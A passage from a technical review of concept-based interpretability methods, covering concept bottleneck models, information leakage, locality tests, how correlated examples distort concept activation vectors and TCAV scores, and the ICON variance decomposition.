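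A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow crown. It checked whether the patch for one concept was closer to that concept's part than to the other part. The model scored 52% with class-level labels and 57% with image-level labels, against 50% for chance, so it was poor at telling parts of the same colour apart even with the better labels.

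Next, the researchers blurred the part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the patch-based model with class-level labels, the average drop was 0.437 on the scale from -1 to 1. That was 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area, and 0.153 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. The drop was much larger for head attributes (0.755) than for all other attributes (0.135).

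Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's concept scores by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user who wanted to know why the prediction had changed would find nearly the same concept scores as before.

The two models had different networks, image crops and score scales, so their drops can't be compared directly. But the CEM result agrees with the finding that a CBM's bill scores stayed high after the bill was erased. The audit doesn't test what happens when a user corrects the scores. According to the audit, corrections can't work as intended if the "yellow belly" score actually responds to the head, because the class predictor has learned to treat that score as evidence of the species.

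### Measuring leakage between concepts and from the task

Ordinary CBM training does not penalize a concept score for encoding other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept loss only requires the score to predict its concept. In principle, a score could encode the whole image and still meet that requirement.

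Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this extra information against the true labels. They use mutual information $I$, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and entropy $H$, the number of bits needed to describe a variable. *Concept-task leakage* is the extra information that the score $\hat{c}_i$ contains about the class $y$:

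$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\; I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\big)}{H(y)}$$

*Interconcept leakage* is the extra information that two scores contain about each other. To compute it, the researchers normalise the mutual information of two variables, $N(a,b) = I(a;b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$, and subtract the value for the true labels from the value for the scores:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

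Both range from 0 to 1. Subtracting the true labels' mutual information matters because correlated attributes contain information about each other, and a good model should reproduce that. For example, two attributes that each occur in half of the images and have a phi of 0.5 have a normalised mutual information of 0.19. If a model's yes/no answers for them are more strongly correlated, with a phi of 0.8, the value rises to 0.53, so the interconcept leakage is 0.34.

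The measures detected problems that accuracy missed. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted every concept and class correctly on computer-generated 3D shapes. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model performed as well as a class predictor trained on true values, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. The second model had higher leakage scores.

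Across several models trained on CUB, the correlation with this drop in accuracy was 0.72 for concept-task leakage and 0.67 for interconcept leakage. For an older measure, it was 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage in these experiments but never removed it.

However, leakage scores measure how far a model goes beyond its labels, not problems in the labels themselves, so they can't detect the species shortcut. A program that names every species correctly and copies that species' row from the table has $\hat{c} = c$ for every concept, so both scores are exactly 0. The scores also can't detect confusion between attributes that always occur together. The true labels for the octagon and the word "stop" already have a normalised mutual information of 1, which no model can exceed.

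Class-level labels may also explain a weak result by Almudévar and colleagues. They trained models on 12 groups of CUB attributes and measured how much the models' representations revealed about the attributes in the other groups, beyond what the training labels revealed. The representations revealed 3.8% of the possible additional information, both for a CBM and for an ordinary network. A training penalty on extra information lowered this to 2.4%, a change within the margin of error, while species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. With class-level labels, 12 groups of attributes probably narrow down the species so far that little information about the other attributes remains to leak.

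### Tests of locality

Raman and colleagues ask whether each concept score depends only on the part of the image where the concept is. Their first measure searches for the most damaging change outside that part:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\; \max_{x'}\; \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

Here $x'$ can be any image identical to $x$ inside the region of concept $j$. The researchers tested this on simple images of triangles and squares, in which the shapes were independent of each other. For every network they tried, they could change at least 40% of the concept predictions without altering the relevant shape. Larger networks' predictions were generally easier to change this way.

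There was no correlation to exploit here, so correlated labels are not the only reason that scores respond to the wrong region. The audit of CUB could not have shown this, because CUB's attributes are correlated. However, the search allows any pixel values outside the region, however unnatural, so it shows that a score can be manipulated but not what the score depends on in ordinary photographs.

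A second test used images from the same generator to change the other shapes in a natural way. The scores became reliable only when training included about 75% of the possible shape combinations. With half of the combinations, the concept error was 25%, even though the models had learned every training combination perfectly. More images of the same combinations would not have helped, and the traffic signs have the same limit.

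Raman and colleagues masked one body part at a time in CUB images. Masking the relevant part changed the concept scores about as much as masking an irrelevant one. In photographs of everyday objects, the two effects differed by about 5%. Raman and colleagues also tried giving extra weight to independent samples, as Heidemann and colleagues had proposed, but this didn't make the scores depend more on the relevant region.

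They support these results with a theorem about predicting one concept entirely from others. Suppose that there are $s$ rules of the form "if concept $i$ has this value, concept $j$ has that one". Each rule is right with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and applies to at least a share $\beta$ of the images. Then some predictor has an error of at most

$$\epsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With ten rules that are each 95% reliable and each apply to 30% of the images, the bound is $0.05 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.08$, so the predictor is at least 92% accurate without using the concept's own region. The term $0.7^{10}$ assumes that the rules apply independently. Bird attributes don't meet that assumption, so the bound illustrates the problem better than it predicts accuracy on CUB.

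### Is some leakage useful?

Information leakage isn't always a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that can use only the listed concepts will be inaccurate and few people will want to use it. For example, such a model will struggle to recognise reptiles if its list has no concept for scales.

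The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that stands for the concept and a remainder $R_i$. With $R$ for all the remainders together, the conditions are

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The condition on the left requires the remainders to supply whatever the concepts lack for predicting the class. The one on the right requires the information about each concept to stay in that concept's own part, so that a correction changes what it should.

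To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the class prediction after replacing every concept with its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The main experiment cut CUB to 22 concepts from seven randomly chosen groups. An independently trained CBM reached 47.6% species accuracy. A model with 500 additional units that had no concept labels, trained with the new loss, reached 73.3%. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the CBM's, and correcting those predictions raised its species accuracy further. For an average species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, compared with 4.5 for two CBMs that differed only in their random starting point. Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.0.

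These results contradict the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. They are weaker evidence against the findings of the CUB audit, for two reasons.

The defence of leakage depends on the concept list being incomplete, and whether CUB's list is incomplete depends on which labels are used. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the 112 class-level concepts complete by construction, because each species has its own profile. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete, because the image-level labels identify only 37.5% of birds. Both are correct for the labels they describe. The vote made the list complete by giving every bird the profile of its species. On the standard benchmark, then, the class-level labels leave no missing information for leakage to supply, but a model still needs information beyond the attributes visible in the photograph.

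The other reason is that none of the defence's measures shows which part of the image a score comes from. Concept accuracy, the effect of corrections and the weights would all look good for a model that recognises "yellow belly" from the head. The supposedly leak-free CBM is not a reliable baseline, because its concept predictor also learns from class-level labels. The audit found the head shortcut in a model trained on concept labels alone. Espinosa Zarlenga sets such shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks.

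The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. According to the audit, some leakage can be useful, and researchers need only find its source before they credit the concepts. A separate set of unlabelled units, as in the 73.3% model, at least shows that the concepts are only part of the explanation. Species information inside the "yellow belly" score is worse because a user cannot notice it.

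### Synthetic benchmarks with known concepts

Researchers can't use CUB to determine how a model behaves when a concept is missing, because nobody knows the complete list of concepts for a real bird. CUB also has every problem that Skirzyński and colleagues looked for in concept datasets: noisy labels, missing labels, subjective concepts and no clear practical use. They therefore built two artificial tasks in which they control the concepts and the rule that links them to the class.

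One task sorts cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. With the right seven concepts, a CBM was 84.5% accurate, and correcting all of its concepts raised this to 92.0%. An ordinary network reached 88%. The researchers then replaced the concept for foot shape with six concepts for specific kinds of foot. The training set had only these six kinds, but the test set had ten. Even with every concept corrected, the CBM now reached only 85.7%. Its accuracy was 77% on robots with a new kind of foot, because none of its concepts could describe their feet.

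This directly tests whether leakage can fill a gap in the concept list. Three other models, including a CEM, could pass extra image information to the class predictor, but none beat the ordinary network, even with perfect corrections. The CEM's vectors did contain the shape of the new feet, since a probe trained on robots with new feet recovered it with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on robots with familiar feet were 30% to 90% accurate. The information had leaked, but in a form that a class predictor trained on the familiar feet couldn't use reliably.

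Leakage did more damage when developers used software to choose or label the concepts, as many now do to save money. With labels from CLIP, correcting every concept lowered the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, the researchers rounded the models' own concept scores to yes or no and fed them back in, leaving every yes-or-no answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. The class predictors had relied on fine differences in the scores, which any correction erased. The CEM lost almost no accuracy, mainly because few of its predictions were uncertain enough to trigger a correction.

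The other task is to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The concepts are the 27 rules for rows, columns and blocks, and the board is valid only if all of them hold. This structure suits a CBM well. When the models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided by themselves, a CBM could decide about 80% of all boards, and an ordinary network less than 3%.

At a lower image resolution, the CBM's share fell to 59%, although each concept detector was only a few points less accurate. If a detector is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error on a board is $1 - 0.99^{27} \approx 24\%$. At a 3% error rate, the chance is 56%. Many explanations can therefore contain errors even when average concept accuracy is high. On CUB, 95% accuracy over 112 concepts means five or six wrong labels per photograph on average.

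Skirzyński and colleagues expect the mechanisms to carry over to real tasks, but not the exact percentages, since the robots and boards are much simpler than real images. They found the same drop in accuracy after corrections on two real datasets.

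## How correlated examples distort concept activation vectors

If two attributes occur together in the example images for a concept activation vector (CAV), the vector for one can also contain the other, even if the network itself keeps them separate. The CAV can therefore misrepresent a network that has learned the concepts correctly, whereas a bottleneck model that confuses two concepts has itself learned them incorrectly.

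In an early example, Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to the vector all showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the photographs wore suits. The researchers suggest using this kind of sorting to find biases in the example images.

### How one concept's vector picks up another

Suppose that a network layer represents two concepts by two directions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and that an image's activations are

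$$a = c_1 u_1 + c_2 u_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to either concept. An ideal CAV for concept 1 would point along $u_1$.

The simplest way to compute a CAV is to take the mean activations of the images with the concept and subtract the mean of those without it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend this difference of means, and newer methods such as *ConEx* (2026), which draws saliency maps for concepts, also use it. In the model above, images with concept 1 have the mean $u_1 + P(c_2 \mid c_1)\,u_2$, and images without it have the mean $P(c_2 \mid \text{not } c_1)\,u_2$. The difference is

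$$m_1 = u_1 + d\,u_2, \qquad d = P(c_2 \mid c_1) - P(c_2 \mid \text{not } c_1)$$

The vector is therefore free of concept 2 only if that concept is equally common in both sets of images. Each additional concept adds its own term, even if nobody has labelled it.

For the digits 1 and 2 on German traffic signs, $d$ is about 0.49, based on the counts given earlier. A CAV for "1" made from these images would contain about half as much of the direction for "2" as of the direction for "1". For a "2" CAV, $d$ is 0.83, because most images with a 2 also show a 1.

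The two values of $d$ for a pair multiply to $\phi^2$. A moderate phi can therefore hide a large distortion of one of the two vectors:

| CAV for | Also contains | Phi | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | "2" | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| "2" | "1" | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| octagonal | white border | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| white border | octagonal | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| wild animals | red border | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| octagonal | "stop" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

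Although the phi coefficient between the wild animals symbol and the red border is close to zero, the symbol's concept activation vector contains more than a quarter of the red border's direction. The vectors for the octagon and the word "stop" are identical.

### Why a small overlap can give a TCAV score of 1

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative. Take a class whose output ignores concept 1 but rises with concept 2. If $g$ is the gradient of the class output, then $g \cdot u_1 = 0$ and $g \cdot u_2 > 0$, so

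$$g \cdot m_1 = d\,(g \cdot u_2)$$

This is positive for every image whenever $d$ is positive, so the TCAV score for concept 1 is 1 even though the class doesn't depend on concept 1. The score is the same at $d = 0.01$ as at $d = 1$.

The effect is clearest in a layer followed only by a linear output, where the gradient is the same for every image. Aslam and colleagues prove that the score in such a layer is always 0 or 1, depending only on the sign of the product of the class weights and the CAV. Nicolson and colleagues exclude these layers from their tests for this reason.

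The score can even indicate the wrong direction of influence. The 20 km/h sign has a 2 but no 1, so a 1 in the image should lower a network's output for "speed limit 20". Suppose a step along the direction for "1" changes this output by -1, and a step along the direction for "2" changes it by +3. Along the CAV for "1", the change is $-1 + 0.49 \times 3 = 0.47$. The TCAV score is 1, and a user would wrongly conclude that the digit 1 supports the prediction.

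The same calculation applies to the scores near 1 that Aslam and colleagues found for neckties on the class "not blond". In CelebA, 98.7% of the people with a necktie are not blond, compared with 84.1% of those without one, so $d$ is about 0.15. In the linear model, a network that used only hair would also score 1. The high scores therefore can't confirm that the vectors point in the right direction, as Aslam and colleagues take them to.

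*ICON decomposition* (2026) similarly describes the general problem that a concept's score includes the contribution of correlated concepts. The score also changes with the auditing dataset, a source of error separate from the vector itself.

### What the comparison with random vectors catches

TCAV's significance test compares the concept's scores with the scores of vectors each made from two random sets of images. Concept 2 is about equally common in both sets. Any imbalance is accidental and can favor either set, so these vectors' scores average about 0.5.

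Nicolson and colleagues use 30 CAVs per concept, each trained on the same positive examples but a new random set of negative ones. They count a concept as significant if a t-test comparing its scores with those of random vectors gives a p-value below 0.01. If the true $d$ is close to zero, accidental imbalances outweigh it, so the score varies between repetitions and the concept usually fails the test.

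The test doesn't detect a stable correlation, since every new set of negatives gives about the same $d$. It can also miss a chance imbalance in the positive examples, because these stay the same in every repetition. Suppose that half of all images show concept 2, and someone collects 30 positive examples of an unrelated concept 1. The share of these examples that show concept 2 will typically differ from half by about nine percentage points. If it is nine points too high, $d$ will be positive in about 84% of the repetitions, even with 30 new negatives each time. The average score would be about 0.84, and with 500 repetitions the result would be statistically significant.

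A score that used the size of the derivative, an option Kim and colleagues mention in their original paper, would be less sensitive to a small $d$. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of positive signs with a smooth function, because the jump at zero makes scores unstable. A derivative barely above zero then no longer counts as much as a large one. But a large $d$ would still look the same as real use of the concept.

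### What a linear classifier does differently

The original method uses a linear classifier's weights instead of a difference of means. The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate for a least-squares classifier, which minimizes the average squared error in predicting $c_1$ from the activations.

Assume that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are at right angles and have length 1, and that the noise has the same variance $s$ in every direction. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the variances of the two concept labels, and $k$ their covariance. The classifier's weights along the two directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$, then satisfy

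$$\begin{pmatrix} v_1 + s & k \\ k & v_2 + s \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} v_1 \\ k \end{pmatrix}$$

and solving for their ratio gives

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{s\,k}{(v_2 + s)\,v_1 - k^2}$$

Without noise, the ratio is zero as long as the two concepts don't always coincide, because the activations along $u_1$ determine $c_1$ exactly and the classifier doesn't need $u_2$. With noise, $u_2$ provides extra evidence about $c_1$, so the classifier uses it. As the noise grows, the ratio approaches $k / v_1$, which equals $d$. When the concepts always coincide, $v_1 = v_2 = k$ and the ratio is 1 for any amount of noise.

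For the digits 1 and 2, with equally many images with and without a 1, the variances are 0.25 and 0.19 and the covariance is 0.12:

| Noise variance $s$ | Weight on "2" relative to "1" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| very large | 0.49 |

At a noise variance of 1, the noise is typically as large as the shift the concept causes. In this model, the classifier's vector is always purer than the difference of means. But TCAV counts only signs, so with enough example images, a ratio of 0.04 distorts its score as much as a ratio of 0.49.

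Both formulas assume that the concepts' effects are additive and that each concept shifts the activations in the same way in every image. The result for the classifier also assumes that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular, that noise is equal in every direction, and that there are enough images to estimate all the variances.

Concept classifiers are often trained on too few images to determine a single vector. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers on 50 images with a concept and 50 without, using a layer with far more units than there were images. For all 148 concepts tested, the classifier separated the training images perfectly. Many different vectors can do this, and the data can't show which of them leaves out the correlated concept. The researchers were surprised by how similar the classifiers' vectors were to the differences between the mean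 activations of images with and without each concept.

A common fix for small datasets is ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. In the formula above, this is equivalent to raising the noise variance from $s$ to $s + \lambda$, so a stronger penalty moves the ratio towards $d$. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows in a more general setting that ridge regression with a large penalty gives the difference of means when the two sets are the same size. The classifier's advantage may therefore be small in practice.

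Pahde and colleagues reach the opposite ranking. In three datasets where they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph, they measured the true change in activations. In every layer they tested, the difference of means was closer to this change than a classifier's weights were, although the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

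One proposed explanation is that when noise is stronger in some directions than in others, a classifier's vector turns away from the noisier directions, even if this also turns it away from the concept. In a two-dimensional example where the class didn't depend on the concept, the sensitivity measured with the classifier's vector changed with the angle of the noise, but it stayed at zero when measured with the difference of means.

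In that example, however, the noise was unrelated to the concept label. The difference of means averages out unrelated signals but keeps correlated ones in full. The better method therefore depends on whether uneven noise or correlation is the bigger problem in the example images. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work.

Aslam and colleagues found that the difference of means usually gave steadier scores. For a ResNet-50 network on skin lesions, the average standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for a support vector machine, the usual classifier for CAVs. But greater stability doesn't show that a vector represents only its intended concept, because a vector that always contains the same share of another concept is also stable.

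### Red triangles in a synthetic dataset

Nicolson and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on images they generated themselves. In their dataset, Elements, each image shows four objects, and each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. A small network learned to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". They compared three versions of the training data, first published in 2024:

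- In $E_1$, all combinations are equally likely.
- In $E_2$, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be blue or green.
- In $E_3$, all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles.

They then measured the cosine similarity of the CAVs, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity in $E_1$ and a slight positive similarity in $E_2$. In $E_3$, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept trained with different negative examples.

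The linear model predicts this order. In $E_2$, nine combinations of colour and shape remain, and all red objects are triangles. If the combinations are equally common, a quarter of the other objects are triangles, so $d$ is 0.75 for the red vector. If each colour and shape also had its own direction, orthogonal to the others, the differences of means for red and triangle would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The researchers used linear classifiers and describe the similarity as small, which suggests that the classifiers removed much of the overlap.

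What remained still affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles", a class whose definition doesn't involve colour. Only stripes and triangle had high scores across several layers in $E_1$, but red also had a high score in $E_2$.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red and that the high score is an artefact of the similar vectors. Their evidence is that the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images (out of 5,000) that contain a striped triangle. Many striped triangles in $E_2$ are blue or green, so the network can classify them without red, but it may still use red when it is present.

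In $E_2$, every striped red object is a striped triangle. A network could therefore respond to any striped object that is triangular or red without making a mistake on this dataset. Only a striped red object of another shape, such as a square, could reveal the error, and $E_2$ has none.

Such a rule is also plausible. Classifiers could easily identify colours in every layer of the network but had more trouble with shapes in an early one, so red may have been the more available feature. The high score for red could come from the distorted vector, from real use of the colour, or from both. The program could generate striped red squares to test this, taking only 0.004 seconds per image. If they raised the output for "striped triangles" more than striped blue squares did, the network would be using red.

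The direct test for entanglement has a similar flaw. In $E_2$, the red vector matched images of triangles better than it matched random images. But some of those triangles were red, so a vector that represented only red would have done the same. A fair test would use only blue and green triangles.

In ordinary photographs, concept vectors can be similar because the concepts appear in the same scenes. For a network trained on ImageNet, the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were bicycle, road and hedge. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the similarity to hedge to their example images, many of which showed hedges next to a road or path. A high cosine similarity is therefore a useful warning sign of correlated examples. Erogullari and colleagues try to remove this similarity on CelebA by making the vectors orthogonal.

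### How the negative examples shape the vector

Since $d$ compares the positive examples with the negative ones, changing only the negatives changes the vector. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues make this point for CAVs in general. If the activations of concept and non-concept images have means $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$ and covariances $\Sigma_2$ and $\Sigma_1$, the difference of means has

$$\text{mean} = \mu_2 - \mu_1, \qquad \text{covariance} = \frac{\Sigma_1}{n_1} + \frac{\Sigma_2}{n_2}$$

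where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images. More images reduce the random variation, but they don't change the mean, which contains the correlated concepts.

Schnoor and colleagues (2025) describe the choice of non-concept images as rather arbitrary and largely overlooked in earlier work. To show how far the scores can move in the worst case, they altered a CAV so that the derivatives for chosen classes moved towards the signs they wanted. Nobody would collect examples with this effect by accident, so the result does not show how far the scores usually move.

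Negative examples matter even when the network represents each concept separately. In the Elements dataset, the CAVs for different colours had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues say this is because the network has learned that an object can't have two colours at once.

But the example images alone could produce the same result. Compared with random images, red images contain more red and also less blue and green. With three equally common colours, the red vector is proportional to

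$$u_{\text{red}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{blue}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{green}}$$

even if the three directions in the network are at right angles. A least-squares classifier gives the same vector. Any two of the colour vectors then have a cosine similarity of -0.5, and with six colours it would be -0.2. The researchers did find weaker negative similarities in a version of Elements with six colours. The negative values therefore don't show that the network encodes "not blue" as part of "red".

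Some methods choose negatives that show other concepts. For a *relative CAV*, Kim and colleagues compare striped images with dotted and meshed ones, and *ConEx* also takes its negatives from other concepts. This removes what the textures have in common, but the vector then also encodes the contrast between them. If half of the negatives are dotted, $d$ is -0.5 for "dotted". A class that responds negatively to dots could then get a high score for "striped" without responding to stripes.

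Another option is to take all the examples from one class. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends this for attributes that accompany a class by accident. Otherwise, the difference of means also contains the features that define the class. In the invented face collection described earlier, for example, all the people with beards are men, but only 41% of those without are, so the beard vector has a $d$ of 0.59 for "male". With examples from men only, $d$ is zero. This approach can't work with class-level labels, because all the images of a class then have the same label and there are no negatives.

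### A skin cancer example

Nicolson and colleagues also show how the choice of negatives can affect a medical application. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for properties that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. Each CAV used 70 example images from an expert-labelled dataset.

With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were 50 to 65% accurate, barely better than guessing. Using images labelled "absent" for the property in question instead raised accuracy to 60 to 75%. Classifiers for possible distractions, such as a ruler in the picture, were much more accurate, at 80 to 90%.

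As a side effect of the new negatives, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones and zero or less with every other concept's vector. This pattern didn't appear with random negatives. The researchers suspect that the shared negative set caused this, and they conclude that the vectors don't represent their intended concepts.

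Using the same negative images for two concepts can make their vectors similar. If two difference-of-means vectors consisted only of random noise but shared their negatives, their cosine similarity would be about 0.5, because half of the variation in each vector comes from those images.

Another, more harmless explanation is that both vectors partly represent whether any vessels are visible, since the images labelled "absent" show neither regular nor irregular ones. In that case, only the vectors' names would be wrong. Using irregular vessels as the negatives for regular ones would remove the shared part.

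The problems were not visible in the TCAV scores, which were mostly consistent across layers for both kinds of negatives. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that the network uses the same features as a doctor. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless reject both sets, one because of its low accuracy and the other because of its odd similarities.

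### Accurate vectors for the wrong feature

Low accuracy is a good reason to distrust a CAV, but high accuracy is a weak reason to trust one. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this by building CAVs that had never seen their concept. They used a network trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on images with and without horses.
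2. Run it on other images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse images.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both classifiers on new images, half of them with horses.

Across the 148 concepts, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy. The second classifiers reached 74%, although none of their training images showed the concept. Random guessing would score 50%, so the second classifiers kept about three quarters of the ordinary classifiers' advantage over guessing.

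The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary CAVs comes from spurious correlations.

The experiment shows that accuracy can't prove that a CAV represents its concept. It is less clear how much of an ordinary CAV is spurious. The second classifier's training images were selected using the ordinary classifier, so the two vectors would be somewhat similar in any case. Some false positives may also share real features of the concept. A cow misclassified as a horse has four legs and a long head, and a vector that responds to these captures part of a horse's appearance.

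For separate evidence, the researchers generated images that matched each vector as closely as possible. The images for "car" included road and vegetation, which became much less prominent after the researchers subtracted the part of the vector that it shared with the second classifier's vector. The "building" vector often responded to the upper corners of photographs, perhaps because sky there shows that a picture was taken outdoors.

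### How much correlation a classifier can tolerate

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025) found that classifiers cope with correlations of up to about 0.5, but it used text, not images. The researchers generated about 382,000 English sentences from a set of grammar rules and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then raised the correlation between two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating sentences that had both. The classifiers took as input the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

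The study scored each classifier by how well its output correlated with the true label. Scores fell once the correlation in the training data passed 0.5, but the classifiers still did better than the unsupervised methods tested until that correlation reached about 0.9.

A steady score of this kind doesn't guarantee a pure vector. In the linear model, suppose that a CAV is $u_1 + d\,u_2$, that there is no noise, and that the two concepts are equally common and unrelated in the test data. The correlation between the CAV's output and the true label is then

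$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d^2}}$$

This is 0.98 for a $d$ of 0.2, 0.89 for 0.5 and 0.74 for 0.9. A vector that contains a fifth of another concept would look almost perfect by this measure but could still give the wrong TCAV score. The threshold of 0.5 is for detecting a concept and doesn't apply to measuring whether a network uses it.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* notes that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a few examples in which they differ are enough in theory. This is consistent with the least-squares formula, in which any independent samples reduce the unwanted weight to zero if there is no noise. A few such samples are not enough when there is noise and the set of examples is small.

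## Telling attributes a model uses from attributes that are only correlated

A linear probe can predict an attribute from a layer's activations even if the later layers don't use it. For example, a layer might have one unit that responds to round signs and one that responds to red borders, while the output for a class is just twice the value of the "round" unit. A probe could predict the red border perfectly, but switching the "border" unit on or off would not change the output. *ICON decomposition* cites experiments on text models in which researchers erased a property from the activations and the predictions often stayed the same.

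A probe can also succeed on a layer that doesn't represent the attribute, as long as the layer represents something correlated with it. In CelebA, wearing a necktie has a correlation of 0.33 with the label "male", so a probe on a layer that represents only sex could explain $0.33^2 \approx 11\%$ of the variation in the necktie label. If the auditing dataset were instead a collection of faces with a correlation of 0.9, a probe on the same layer of the same network could explain 81%.

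### How ICON works

Rane and colleagues designed ICON (August 2026) to account for such correlations. They ask how much of the variation in a layer each attribute explains, given the other attributes and the class. The user supplies the activations for a set of images as a matrix $H$, with one column per unit, and the labels as a matrix $C$, with one column per attribute and further columns for the class. After standardising all the columns, the method has four steps:

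1. Find the weighted mix of units and the weighted mix of attributes that vary together most strongly. This is partial least squares, an established way to relate two large sets of variables.
2. Subtract from each matrix what its own mix explains, and search the remainder for the next pair of mixes. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. Calculate the share of the layer's variance that each pair explains.
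4. Divide that share among the attributes. The attribute with the largest weight in the mix goes first and gets everything it can explain. Each later attribute gets only what it adds to those before it.

In symbols, the search in step 1 looks for weights $u$ and $v$ of length 1 that solve

$$\max_{u,v}\; \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\, Cv)$$

The mix of attributes $Cv$ is an "independent canonical concept", which gives the method its name. If $h_i = Hu_i$ is the matching mix of units in pair $i$, that pair's share of the variance is

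$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2\, \mathrm{Var}(h_i)\, R_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

where $\gamma_i$ measures how strongly each unit follows $h_i$, and $R_i^2$ is the part of $h_i$ that the attributes and the class explain. An attribute's importance is the sum of what it gets from all the pairs. These sums and the *unexplained share* add up to 1.

The unexplained share lets users see that their list of attributes may be incomplete, and a probe has no equivalent. In the skin cancer networks described below, the share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer and 42 to 55% at the output. Some of this is probably harmless, because hidden layers represent many details that nobody has labelled. But it could also include an unlabelled shortcut, or a labelled attribute that the network represents nonlinearly. Rane and colleagues can't yet separate these possibilities.

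"Importance" in a hidden layer means only that the layer represents the attribute, so the researchers recommend following each attribute from layer to layer. If its share fades before the output, the network probably doesn't use it.

### Dividing variance between correlated attributes

When two attributes are correlated, they explain some of the same variance, and step 4 determines which of them is credited with it. Suppose a layer has a single unit, and attributes A and B have a correlation of 0.8. The table compares ICON with three older rules. Marginal $R^2$ measures what each attribute explains alone, partial $R^2$ measures only what an attribute adds after all the others, and Shapley $R^2$ averages what it adds over every possible order of adding the attributes. Each cell gives the shares for A and B.

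| Rule | The unit responds only to A | The unit responds to both, with weights 1 and 0.9 | A and B always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal $R^2$ | 1.00 and 0.64 | 0.91 and 0.89 | 1 and 1 |
| Partial $R^2$ | 0.36 and 0 | 0.11 and 0.09 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley $R^2$ | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| ICON | 1.00 and 0 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 |

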